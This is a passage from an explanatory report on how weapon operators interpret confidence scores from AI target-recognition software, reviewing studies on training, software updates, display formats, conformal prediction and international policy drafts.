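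Operators learn little about lower scores from feedback on high scores alone. Suppose two operators have seen only boxes scored 0.95 and have correctly learned that 80 percent of them are right. One attributes this to the software being generally good (b = 1.39 and w = 0), and the other attributes it to the score (b = 0 and w = 0.47). When they first see a box scored 0.60, the first operator will give it an 80 percent chance of being right, and the second will give it 55 percent. They can't tell from the boxes they have already seen which estimate is closer to the truth.

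Practice on recorded images avoids most of these problems, because someone has already established what the objects were. Operators can find out immediately whether a label was right, and the practice can include low scores and labels that they would reject. It works only if the recorded scenes and the software match those that operators encounter at work.

### When an update changes the pattern

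People who have learned one scoring pattern can do worse when it changes, even if the change is an improvement. Suppose someone has mastered the overconfident scoring above and accepts only scores above 0.75. Engineers then switch the software to the standard scoring, where the best cut-off is 0.5. If he keeps using 0.75, he will reject 58 percent of the software's right answers, and his accuracy will fall from about 97 percent to 71 percent. These figures are calculated from Li and Steyvers's distributions. They did not test such a switch, and a real person would start relearning at once if he were still shown the correct answers.

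An update can also move the software's mistakes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). They called an update compatible to the extent that the new model still gets right what the old one got right:

compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model got right

In an invented example, the old model is right on 80 of 100 images, and its 20 mistakes are all on images with snow. The operator has learned this, so she accepts the labels on clear images and correctly identifies all the snowy ones herself.

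| | Right on 80 clear images | Right on 20 snowy images | Model total | Compatibility | Operator and model together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 | 0 | 80 | | 100 |
| Update A | 80 | 5 | 85 | 100% | 100 |
| Update B | 65 | 20 | 85 | 81% | 85 |

Both updates raise the model's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. But with update B, the operator accepts 15 wrong labels on clear images and wastes time on snowy ones. Bansal and colleagues showed in an experiment with online workers that a more accurate AI can lower the team's performance in this way. They also found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three real datasets, and proposed a training method that penalises new mistakes more heavily. This method reduces accuracy somewhat, so somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up to keep the operator's experience useful.

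Earlier sections recommended retraining a model for snow overnight, rescaling its scores and switching between models made for different terrain. These may all be good engineering, but each makes some of what operators have learned out of date.

By default, people seem slow to relearn how far to rely on a system. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a US Army Research Laboratory position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues, reviews the research on how trust changes over time. A person's trust at one moment strongly predicts their trust at the next. Failures change it more than successes do, and the adjustments shrink as people gain experience with a system whose reliability stays constant. Trust can therefore lag well behind changes in the system's reliability.

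If that pattern holds after a system is updated, the most experienced operators could be among the slowest to notice the change. This is a guess, because most of the studies used a single system that never changed, as Marusich and colleagues write. They also cite recent work in which people adjusted faster when cued that they were trusting a system too much or too little. A notice such as "version 12 installed" doesn't give operators that cue. They would need to know which kinds of image the new version gets wrong that the old one got right.

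### Short lessons about machine learning

Practice takes many cases with known answers, so a lesson that explains the problem in advance would be easier to provide. Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin have tested several such lessons. In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), they gave people a model's advice on some cases like its training data and some unlike it. People relied on the model more for the cases unlike its training data, where it was less reliable. Making them aware that a model may do worse on different data reduced this over-reliance. Letting them explore charts of the data and the model's performance did not seem to help.

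Their second experiment, *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (2022), compared different tutorials with no tutorial. After a tutorial, people who were good at the task relied less on the model in unfamiliar cases, as they should have. People who were bad at the task relied on the model as much as before, whichever tutorial they had. Participants found the interactive tutorial easier to understand, which is a weak reason to prefer it.

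The split between the two groups makes sense, because a tutorial can teach people to distrust a label on a strange image, but they still have to identify the object themselves. An operator can often take a second look instead of answering at once, so the lesson might help a weak operator more than it helped the weak participants in this study.

Lessons that expose the software's faults can also make people rely on it too little. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether 234 people would learn when to rely on an AI system by debugging it, which meant critically examining where its advice went wrong. Their reliance fell but did not become more appropriate. The researchers suspect that seeing the system's weaknesses so early left people with a poor opinion of it. Similarly, in the experiment on miscalibrated scores, people who heard that the scores were wrong began rejecting too much good advice.

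The same lesson can help some people and harm others. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied 249 people and found that those who overrated their own performance relied on the AI too little. A tutorial helped these people judge themselves better and use the AI more appropriately, but it risked making matters worse for people who had underrated themselves. An instructor who gives a whole class the same warning about automation bias may therefore correct some students and mislead others, and would have to test them individually to find out which.

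In a more recent trial, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned about language models by playing the part of one being trained. They then scored higher than a control group on a scale of AI literacy, 55.2 against 51.4. The largest gain was in data literacy, where they averaged 5.5 against 4.4. The groups did not differ significantly on the two items about AI persuasion, the subject of the study. Literacy scores can evidently rise while the skill that a course is meant to protect hardly changes, so an army that evaluates its AI training with a questionnaire about AI would not learn whether that skill had improved.

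### Teaching where a particular model fails

A lesson can also be about one model instead of machine learning in general. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag tried this in *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2022). They assumed that a person who sees the AI fail on one example will expect it to fail on similar ones, and will rely on it again as the cases become less alike. Their algorithm uses this assumption to pick a small set of examples that together best show where the AI is strong and weak. The learner works through each example with the AI's help, sees the result, and tries to state a rule for when to rely on the AI.

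Crowd workers studied examples of an AI answering questions about passages of text. Those who drew the right lessons from the examples did better at the task afterwards, but they may have been more careful or more able to begin with. The result shows that the method can work for people who understand it. A fair estimate of its benefit to a whole class would have to include those who don't.

For an operator, the equivalent would be a dozen chosen images, such as a launcher under snow that the software missed and a tanker truck it labelled as a launcher at 0.95, each next to a similar image it got right. This seems more useful than a general lecture because it shows the operator what to look for. But the set covers only failures that the testers have found, and an opponent who learns what is in it can avoid those cases. The examples also become outdated when an update changes which images the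 software gets wrong.

### Teaching probability

Some of what operators need to learn is general reasoning about probability, not machine learning. An earlier section worked out the value of an alert by counting launchers among 10,000 vehicles instead of putting percentages into Bayes' rule. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer compared these two methods in *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001). One computer tutorial taught people to insert probabilities into the formula, and another taught them to first translate the problem into whole numbers of cases.

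People taught the formula and people taught to use whole numbers applied what they had learned to new problems about equally well. The whole-number group improved more at first and kept more of the improvement when retested later. The formula is easy to forget, and someone who half remembers it may put the hit rate where the false alarm rate should go. With whole numbers, a person only has to remember to imagine 10,000 vehicles and can work out the rest from there.

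These were written problems that supplied all the numbers. An operator may solve them perfectly in class and still not consider the base rate when a box appears on the screen. Nobody seems to have tested whether operators apply the training when they work at a screen.

*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four years of tournaments, sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which people estimated the chances of real political events. Some participants took a training module on probability and common errors of judgement, which lasted less than an hour. Their forecasts were 6 to 11 percent more accurate than those of a control group.

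The measure was the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. An improvement of 10 percent would lower an average score of 0.20 to 0.18. That is small, but it is a lot for an hour's work, and it recurred every year. Forecasters had days to think and eventually learned the outcome of every question, while an operator may have only seconds and never learn the outcome. The training also taught people to produce their own probabilities, which is a different skill from deciding what to do with a machine's.

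Understanding a score may matter less than having a good rule for when to rely on it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment in which 20 people each solved ten difficult picture puzzles. They saw the AI's answer and its probability for every option. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles, and the people were right 60.5 percent of the time.

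The researchers then calculated how well a simple rule would have done with the same information. The rule was to accept the AI's answer when the gap between the AI's two highest probabilities was large enough, and otherwise to keep the person's answer.

| | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People shown probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
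| The rule | 95.0% | 31.2% | 69.5% |

Almost all the gain came from accepting good answers that people had rejected. The rule was slightly worse than people at catching mistakes. Cohen and colleagues did not teach the rule to anyone. They applied it to existing answers after the experiment, so a new group might gain less from it. For a decision to attack, the rule would also have to treat accepting a wrong answer very differently from rejecting a right one. Still, the result suggests that people lose a good deal by weighing each score afresh, and that a trainer might recover some of that loss by teaching a fixed procedure.

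### What people with more knowledge of AI do

Another approach is to compare people who already know different amounts about AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on features such as wing shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds. In most of these, an adviser offered an identification and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

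Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's AI background on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. They expected people with a little background to rely on AI the most, because they know enough to be impressed but not enough to see its limits. Their fitted curve seems to support this. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most.

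The fall in switching among people with the most background is uncertain. The paper's coefficients give the 16 percent figure only at an index of 1.0, and nobody in the sample scored above 0.90. At 0.86, the highest score in the paper's summary of its data, the same curve gives about 19 percent, which is close to the rate for people with no background. The curve peaks at an index of about 0.42, but three quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31, so by this estimate more background went with more switching for most people. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, at around 0.2, so the two analyses differ on how much a person has to know before reliance starts to fall.

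Switching also doesn't by itself show over-reliance, since the advice was right in about half the cases and a good operator should change a wrong answer after right advice. The paper's appendix has more useful evidence. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of consequential switches that went from wrong to right rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased. People with more background may have been better at telling good advice from bad, at least when they were unsure of themselves.

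Even so, the study did not assign anyone to learn about AI. People score higher on the index for having used translation software and recognising that it involves AI, which few instructors would count as training. Only 25 of about 9,000 people got both of the index's quiz questions completely right, because the questions were either very hard or oddly worded.

### West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The study is the best public evidence on how future officers respond to AI advice about targets.

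| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not change their answer after right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The second and third rows show shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

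Kahn and colleagues call the third row algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets reject correct advice as often as civilians do. The figure can't support that conclusion. About half of the advice was correct, so 44.4 percent of all trials is nearly nine in ten of the trials with correct advice. Cadets did not reject the AI's advice in all of those trials, since many had presumably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. To measure aversion, one would count only the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.

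Cadets did follow wrong advice less often than civilians, but this does not show that military training was the cause. The civilians were right in 52 percent of their practice rounds, and guessing between the two possible answers would average 50 percent. Someone who is almost guessing has good reason to take advice, and will be misled when it is wrong. Cadets could more often see the answer for themselves. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

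Skill at the task also seems to matter in other fields. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested the wrong label, tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and online workers 75.5 percent. Without an AI suggestion, the two groups did not differ significantly on the same kind of question. So professional experience gave the tutors some protection against bad advice.

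The cadets and civilians also differed in ways unrelated to a course on AI. The cadets were all from one American institution, mostly men, and more likely to study science or engineering. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on technology. That is fair for the pictures, but attitudes to advice from an AI may well have changed. Kahn and colleagues accept that some of the cadets' greater AI background reflects the later date.

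In the adjusted analysis, AI background made no detectable difference to how often people followed wrong advice, as it should have if knowledge of AI protected the cadets. Something else could explain the cadets' result. They may have been more careful, better at identifying aircraft, or more used to sticking to a decision. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training was responsible. West Point could test this by teaching a randomly chosen half of a class before the survey and the other half after it.

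Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, which looks like a result an instructor would want to produce. The civilians in this comparison hardly distinguished between the two. The papers call the well-tested adviser "high confidence", which can mislead a reader who is thinking of scores, because the phrase described the adviser's history and stayed the same whichever aircraft was on the screen. Neither survey tested how soldiers would treat a 0.95 differently from a 0.60, because neither showed a confidence score for an individual object.

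### Which training has evidence behind it

Practice with prompt and truthful answers has the strongest support, because Li and Steyvers measured the judgement it was meant to improve and found a large improvement. This evidence applies to scores that separate right answers from wrong ones well and to software that stays the same. Whole-number reasoning has the next strongest support. It has held up in tests some time after the lesson, though only on written problems. Teaching people where a particular model fails is promising for those who understand the examples, but it has to be redone when the model changes.

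General lessons about AI have much weaker support. They helped people who were already good at the task, but sometimes led others to reject good advice, and they can raise a literacy score without changing what people do. Experience using AI is an even weaker safeguard, since moderate experience was associated with more switching in the nine-country survey.

There is no direct evidence on whether operators still read scores correctly months after a course, whether they do so when tired or under fire, or whether any lesson prepares them for an update they have not yet seen. An army that buys a course today therefore doesn't know whether it will work in these situations, and will find out only if it records its operators' decisions before and after the course.

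## Changing what the screen shows

Operators forget their training, and each software update makes some of it out of date. An army could instead change the display so that operators can take what they see at face value. In *Military AI*, an opinion article credited to Real Clear Wire, Burak Oktenli argues that armies must change the display because the problem can't be solved on the operator's side.

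### The case for design over training

His argument has four steps:

1. The meaning of a score changes with conditions. A score of 87 percent means something real in situations like those in the tests, and almost nothing outside them.
2. Operators can't see the change, because both scores look the same on the screen.
3. Training teaches people a fixed meaning, so it can't prepare them for a number whose meaning shifts.
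4. The system therefore has to make the correction, not the operator.

Oktenli wants every score to come with the range of situations in which testers validated the system, and to state whether the present case falls inside it. If the case falls outside, or if calibrated confidence is too low for the stakes, some of the system's authority to act should pass to the human. An air-defence battery that fires automatically at missiles, for example, would again need a human's permission to fire. He points out that an army can write this requirement into a contract and audit it, which it can't do with an instruction to "trust the system appropriately".

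The first step is well supported. The second is only half true. An operator can see that it is snowing and may have information the software lacks, such as that the enemy set out decoys last week, but can't see how much the snow has raised the error rate. The third step is the weakest, because a course can teach that 0.95 means one thing in the desert and something unknown in snow. In the coloured-dots experiment, people worked out a misleading score within 50 trials, although they saw the right answer every time.

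The conclusion also assumes that the system can tell when conditions have changed, and no method can detect every change. Somebody has to decide which situations count as tested and where to set the cut-offs, and an operator who doesn't know what was decided can't notice when those decisions no longer make sense. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College article, lists possible grounds for trusting a targeting aid, including where its data came from, how it was validated and how it performs across contexts. A box drawn around a truck on the screen shows none of this, so someone at the console has to be able to ask about it and act on the answer.

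Handing authority back also has drawbacks, because the operator gets the decision when the image is strange, the software has just stopped helping and there may be little time. Operators who rarely have to identify anything unaided will probably be bad at it, so Oktenli's design needs people with more practice at the hardest cases. An enemy could also trigger the handover by making a scene look unfamiliar. His proposal is strongest for systems that can fire by themselves, where holding fire is a safe default more often than not. Where a human already approves every strike, the system has less authority to give up, though Oktenli would answer that such approval is often a formality.

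### Drawing the same score differently

The easiest change is to keep the score but display it in a form that people find easier to read. US Army researchers Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tried this with soldiers in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*. They put the soldiers in a virtual street where a figure in camouflage walked towards them. The soldiers had to identify the figure as friendly or enemy by its uniform pattern while watching nearby windows for a civilian.

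Each soldier used three displays. The first showed a plain box around the figure, the second added a bar that filled from "100% friendly" when empty to "100% enemy" when full, and the third replaced the bar with a row of ten dots. Earlier research had found that people understand "8 out of 10" better than "80 percent", so the researchers expected the dots to work best. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure came closer.

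Thirty-six soldiers took part and the analysis covers 29. Neither the bar nor the dots made them more accurate overall. The displays did affect which mistakes soldiers made about figures in the clearest camouflage:

| Display | "Enemy" calls that were wrong, near start | "Friendly" calls that were wrong, near start | "Enemy" calls that were wrong, far start | "Friendly" calls that were wrong, far start |
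|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 10% | 34% | 18% | 38% |
| Bar | 10% | 27% | 39% | 39% |
| Dots | 5% | 28% | 33% | 37% |

With the plain box, soldiers were careful about calling anyone an enemy, presumably because of their training. A wrong "enemy" call here means shooting a friend. They stayed careful with all three displays when the figure started 50 metres away, but lost that caution with the bar and the dots when it started at 75 metres.

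These figures are rough. The likely range is 6 to 34 percent for the plain box's 18 percent, and 20 to 47 percent for the dots' 33 percent. The bar's 39 percent falls outside its published range of 1 to 22 percent, so at least one of those numbers is a misprint. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when they could not see the target well. If so, they relied on it at the distance where it was least accurate.

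Time pressure may have mattered more than the display. In the same group's earlier study, *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), soldiers took 15.7 seconds on average to decide and misjudged 6.6 percent of the clearest figures. In the later study, a points system encouraged soldiers to decide quickly. They took 3.3 seconds, and the error rate was about 27 percent. The soldiers and the side task also differed between the studies, so the increase in errors can't be attributed to speed alone. Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026), in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, argue that explanations meant to be read offline are poorly suited to such work. A display tested only on people with time to think may do little to help someone who has three seconds to decide.

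Bartlett and McCarley (2019) found a similar result with a simpler task in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*. People judged whether an image held more blue or more orange dots, with help from an aid that was right 93 percent of the time. In three experiments, the aid gave its answer and showed the strength of its evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a verbal phrase, or a phrase with a graphic. People performed about equally well with every format, but well below what they could have achieved.

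A simple calculation shows how much they could have gained. Suppose a person working alone is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the aid's. Weighing both sources of evidence perfectly would make them right about 95.5 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent if they always copied the aid and 86.5 percent if they tossed a coin at each disagreement. Showing the score more clearly doesn't teach people how to weigh it against their own judgement.

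Layout has helped in at least one experiment. *Beyond Identity* (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011) tested four displays for a combat identification aid. Each used either a pie chart or a randomly patterned mesh to show the target's identity and the aid's reliability, either combined in one graphic or separately. In a simulated battle, people relied on the aid more appropriately with the combined graphic, and they told targets apart better with the mesh than with the pie chart. When people saw only brief still scenes, the mesh's advantage appeared only when the aid was less reliable.

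This may not contradict Bartlett and McCarley. Their aid was 93 percent reliable throughout, so people needed to learn its reliability only once. If reliability changes from one target to the next, people have to keep checking it, so it matters whether the display keeps it in view. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) supports this for a tactical map that showed how uncertain the software was about each target's identity. People understood the situation better when a label beside the target showed the probabilities than when they had to hover over a dot to see them, which some users could miss. The sample was small, and the study tested only those two designs.

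The operator still has to know what the number measures, however well the screen displays it. In the Army experiment, half a bar meant that the evidence was evenly balanced between friend and enemy. A soldier used to ordinary detection scores could read three dots out of ten as a weak detection of an enemy, when they meant a 70 percent chance that the target was a friend.

### Correcting the percentage

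Engineers could also correct the score before the operator sees it. They would rescale it to match a reliability table for the current conditions, then adjust for how common targets are. In the earlier example, where one vehicle in 100 was a launcher, the screen would show 16 percent instead of 0.95.

This spares the operator some arithmetic. Recalibration changed little in the rain and loan experiments, but the original forecasts there were only mildly wrong. Replacing 95 percent with 16 percent should have a much larger effect.

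The correction is accurate only if the figures used to calculate it are up to date. Suppose an intelligence officer enters on Monday that one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, and by Friday a missile brigade has moved in and the proportion is one in five. If nobody updates the figure, the screen still shows 16 percent when the true chance is 83 percent.

Another danger is that operators will correct a score twice. An operator who has learned to adjust raw scores for rare targets, but doesn't know the software now does this, would turn 16 percent into 0.2 percent and ignore a real launcher. The display should therefore state what it has corrected for, and the operator needs to know the assumed share of targets, who estimated it and when.

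Printing the count behind the figure would make its weakness easier to see. "18 of 30 right, in snow, this version" gives the same 60 percent, along with the conditions and size of the test. With only 30 cases, the true share could easily be 17 points higher or lower.

### A few levels instead of a number

Many people prefer "high", "medium" and "low", or green, yellow and grey, to a decimal. The software sorts the scores into bands and shows only the band. This removes false precision, since most test sets cannot be used to measure a difference as small as that between 0.94 and 0.96. A colour is also quicker to read.

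The animal-photograph experiment is weak evidence for this design, because its coloured borders separated right answers from wrong ones far better than a target detector's bands would. In Bartlett and McCarley's third experiment, words did no better than the numerical formats.

Bands also discard information that matters when targets are rare. Suppose green means a score of 0.95 or more, on a detector calibrated where half the objects were launchers. Where only one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, a score of 0.95 means a 16 percent chance that the vehicle is a launcher and a score of 0.999 means a 91 percent chance, yet both boxes are green. The engineers could move the cut-off, but that would change what green means, and the operators would have to be told.

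People can blur the boundaries between levels even when they know the rule. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026), 35 people, mostly students, sorted ships on a simulated map without help from software. Ships with up to two warning signs counted as friendly, those with three or four as uncertain, and those with five or more as suspect. The participants classed about 81 percent of ships correctly and rarely mistook a friendly ship for a suspect one or the reverse. In most mistakes, they placed a ship in a neighbouring level, usually the less threatening one.

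The paper's figures show that in two of the three main scenarios, participants missed a larger share of the "suspect" ships than of the "uncertain" ones, although the paper says they misclassified the uncertain ships most often. In one of those two scenarios, they recognised only 60 percent of the suspect ships. The participants assigned the levels themselves rather than reading levels assigned by software, so the experiment is indirect evidence. But it suggests that an analyst who passes on a coloured warning in his own words may soften it.

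To use such a display, an operator needs the share of labels at each level that were right under present conditions.

### "Seen before" and "not seen before"

A warning that the scene is unfamiliar comes closest to what Oktenli asks for. The screen still shows the score but marks the cases where nobody has checked whether the score is sound. An earlier section described the detectors of unfamiliar inputs that would supply this warning, and their limits.

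Suppose the software labels 1,000 objects. It is right about 95 percent of the 800 in familiar scenes and 25 percent of the 200 in unfamiliar ones, which makes 81 percent overall. A detector then puts a warning on 160 of the unfamiliar cases and, by mistake, on 40 of the familiar ones. Among the 800 cases without a warning, 91.5 percent of the labels are right. That is much better than 81 percent, but an operator who takes the absence of a warning as proof that the 95 percent still holds is overconfident, and the 40 unfamiliar cases the detector missed may well include the decoys.

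The software can produce part of this warning without machine learning. It can look up the sensor, viewing angle, weather and model version, and check whether the test record includes that combination. In Major General Simpson's story about the missile recogniser, a check of the viewing angle would have flagged the second sensor before anyone looked at a score.

Schulze and colleagues plan to test another approach, in which a second model uses past cases to learn where the first tends to be wrong, then predicts how reliable the first will be on each new case. They have published only baseline results, without the second model, so nobody yet knows whether it helps.

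It may be better still to show people what information the software has and what it lacks. *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (National Academies, 2023) summarises a 2022 workshop for the US Army at which Karen Feigh of Georgia Tech described a study where people could see the information behind an automated suggestion. They performed better as they learned more about what information the automation had. They also trusted its abilities less and became better at spotting its mistakes. This is encouraging because many displays that lower trust also lead people to reject good advice. A target detector might print "infrared off, last clear view 40 seconds ago" beside the box.

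Operators have to understand that "seen before" describes the picture, not the label. The system can correctly mark a picture of a tanker truck as "seen before" and still label the truck "missile launcher".

### Withholding the label

The software could leave off a doubtful label instead of warning about it. The operator would then see a box marked "unidentified", and the labels that remain would be more likely to be right.

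Whether withholding low-confidence labels helps depends on how well the operator can identify the objects left blank. In an invented example, software labels 100 objects and gets 80 right. With a higher cut-off, it withholds 30 labels, 15 of which would have been right, and gets 65 of the remaining 70 right. If the operator correctly identifies 18 of the 30 blank objects, the team gets 83 right, three more than the software alone. If the operator correctly identifies only 12, the team gets 77 right, three fewer than if the operator had accepted every label.

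That comparison treats every object as needing an answer at once. Before an attack, "unidentified" is usually an acceptable answer, because it leads to a second look or no strike, while a wrong label can lead to a death. This makes withholding labels more attractive for weapons than for most other uses. But too many blank boxes will tempt operators to guess or ask for a lower cut-off.

A blank box also doesn't tell the operator what kind of doubt there is. The software may have good evidence that the object is either a launcher or a fuel truck, or it may have almost no evidence. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, holds that an identification aid has to convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to its user. The transferable belief model is a mathematical method that can assign belief to a group of labels without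 dividing it among them. It might put 0.7 on "launcher or fuel truck" and leave 0.3 uncommitted. Softmax has to divide all the belief among single labels, so it could show 0.45 for each of the two in both situations. An operator told "launcher or fuel truck" knows to look for a tank or a launch rail, while one told "no evidence" should ask for a better picture.

The software must also keep drawing the box when it removes the label. Otherwise, a doubtful object looks the same as empty ground. Operators need to know whether their software keeps the box.

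### A box with no score

One response to the Army's result with bars and dots is to leave the score out. The 2022 Army study tested displays without a score on 40 soldiers, comparing a bounding box, a soft glow around the figure and no aid. The appearance of the aid made little difference to how well the soldiers found and identified figures or noticed civilians in windows, although they liked the glow least. The software also marked some civilians by mistake, and the researchers had told the soldiers to ignore those marks.

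But a hidden score still determines which boxes appear, and an unlabeled box can suggest an identity. Suppose software finds 90 of 100 enemy soldiers but only 45 of 100 friendly ones, because it has seen their uniforms less often. Two thirds of its boxes would be around enemies, even though it doesn't label anyone as friend or enemy.

*Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017) tested soldiers using highlighting with a bias of this kind. The highlighting helped them detect targets, and those who knew about the bias identified targets in line with it. That can be good reasoning if the bias is the same in the field as in the test. If the friendly side changes its uniforms, the bias may disappear while soldiers continue to rely on it. Jamieson discussed the research with Motherboard for *Can Soldiers Trust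 Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*.

An operator who isn't shown the score therefore still needs to know the threshold, how often a box marks a real target in the current setting, and which kinds of target the software tends to miss. He also loses the means of telling a marginal detection from a strong one, which helped the pilots in the icing experiment.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of possible labels, such as "launcher or fuel truck". Engineers choose a rate, say 90 percent, and the method builds the sets so that 90 percent of them contain the true label. At the National Academies workshop, Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania gave the example of a grainy picture of a small rodent. The software may not be able to distinguish a squirrel from a weasel or a muskrat, but it can safely rule out a truck.

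The method can be added to any classifier. It needs some labelled images that the classifier did not train on, called calibration cases. For each one, engineers calculate a misfit value, which can be as simple as one minus the score that the classifier gave the true label. Suppose there are 19 calibration images, with these misfit values in order:

0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.40, 0.48, 0.57, 0.66, 0.80, 0.93

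If a new image of the same kind is ranked by misfit with these 19 images, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. There is therefore an 18 in 20, or 90 percent, chance that its misfit is no higher than the 18th value, 0.80. So the rule includes every label with a misfit of 0.80 or less, which means a score of at least 0.20.

| Image | Launcher | Fuel truck | Crane | Set shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
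| A | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Launcher |
| B | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | Launcher or fuel truck |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Launcher, fuel truck or crane |

The scores don't have to be calibrated. If the classifier is overconfident, it sometimes gives the true label a very low score, so the cut-off drops and the sets grow. A poor classifier's sets still contain the true label 90 percent of the time, but many of them will list nearly every label.

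All of this depends on new cases and calibration cases being, in effect, drawn at random from the same pool. A move from desert to snow breaks that assumption, and so does a change in how common launchers are. If a combine harvester appears and "harvester" is not one of the labels, no set can include the correct label.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Roth warned that the sets could omit the right label for every case in a group that makes up less than 5 percent of the total, while the overall rate stayed at 95 percent. Launchers could easily be such a group. If 30 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, the software could leave "launcher" out of the set every time one appeared and still meet the 95 percent rate. Engineers can calibrate separately for launchers, but a 95 percent rate requires at least 19 launcher images, and preferably many more. Roth noted that groups often overlap,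 such as launchers, distant vehicles and vehicles under cloud, and presented a method that maintains the rate for several overlapping groups at once.

Operators are likely to misread a set with one label. If the software is built so that 90 percent of all sets include the correct label, an operator who sees only "launcher" is likely to think the object has a 90 percent chance of being a launcher. The chance can be lower. Suppose 40 of 100 images get a set that lists all three possible labels, and 60 get a single label. The 40 full sets always include the correct label, so all 10 errors fall among the 60 single labels, and only 83 percent of those are right. Operators need this lower figure because they act mostly on single labels.

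Trials with people have had mixed results. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that contained the true label equally often. The benefit therefore came from varying the size, with short lists for easy cases and long ones for hard cases.

A second experiment, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), by Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, was less favourable. On easy images, people did no better with the sets than with the software's single best guess, and sometimes did worse. The sets, especially short ones, had some advantage on images unlike the training data. The guarantee may no longer hold for such images, so the sets can still help an operator there, but the operator can't rely on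 the promised rate.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) reports a study in which 2,751 participants sorted pictures. They did better when the system made them choose a label from its set than when they could also choose one outside it. That is a good reason to restrict the choice when people are sorting pictures, but a weapon operator has to be free to reject every label in the set, because the software might offer only "launcher or fuel truck" for a school bus.

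## What operators should be taught and how to test them

Operators need training whatever display they use, because they still have to know what the number, colour or missing label means. Governments have accepted this only in general terms. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), a short summary of a declaration the United States drew up that year, lists staff training among the measures but does not describe what the training should contain. Thirty-two states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's article on it (2023), but it is not legally binding.

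### What states have discussed in Geneva

A UN group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, has produced a more detailed text. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), its working draft from December, states should use testing, guidance, training and instructions to make sure that commanders and operators understand what a weapon can and can't do in its expected use. States should also provide understandable interfaces and take steps against automation bias. The draft doesn't mention confidence scores or error rates, so a state could comply with training that covers neither.

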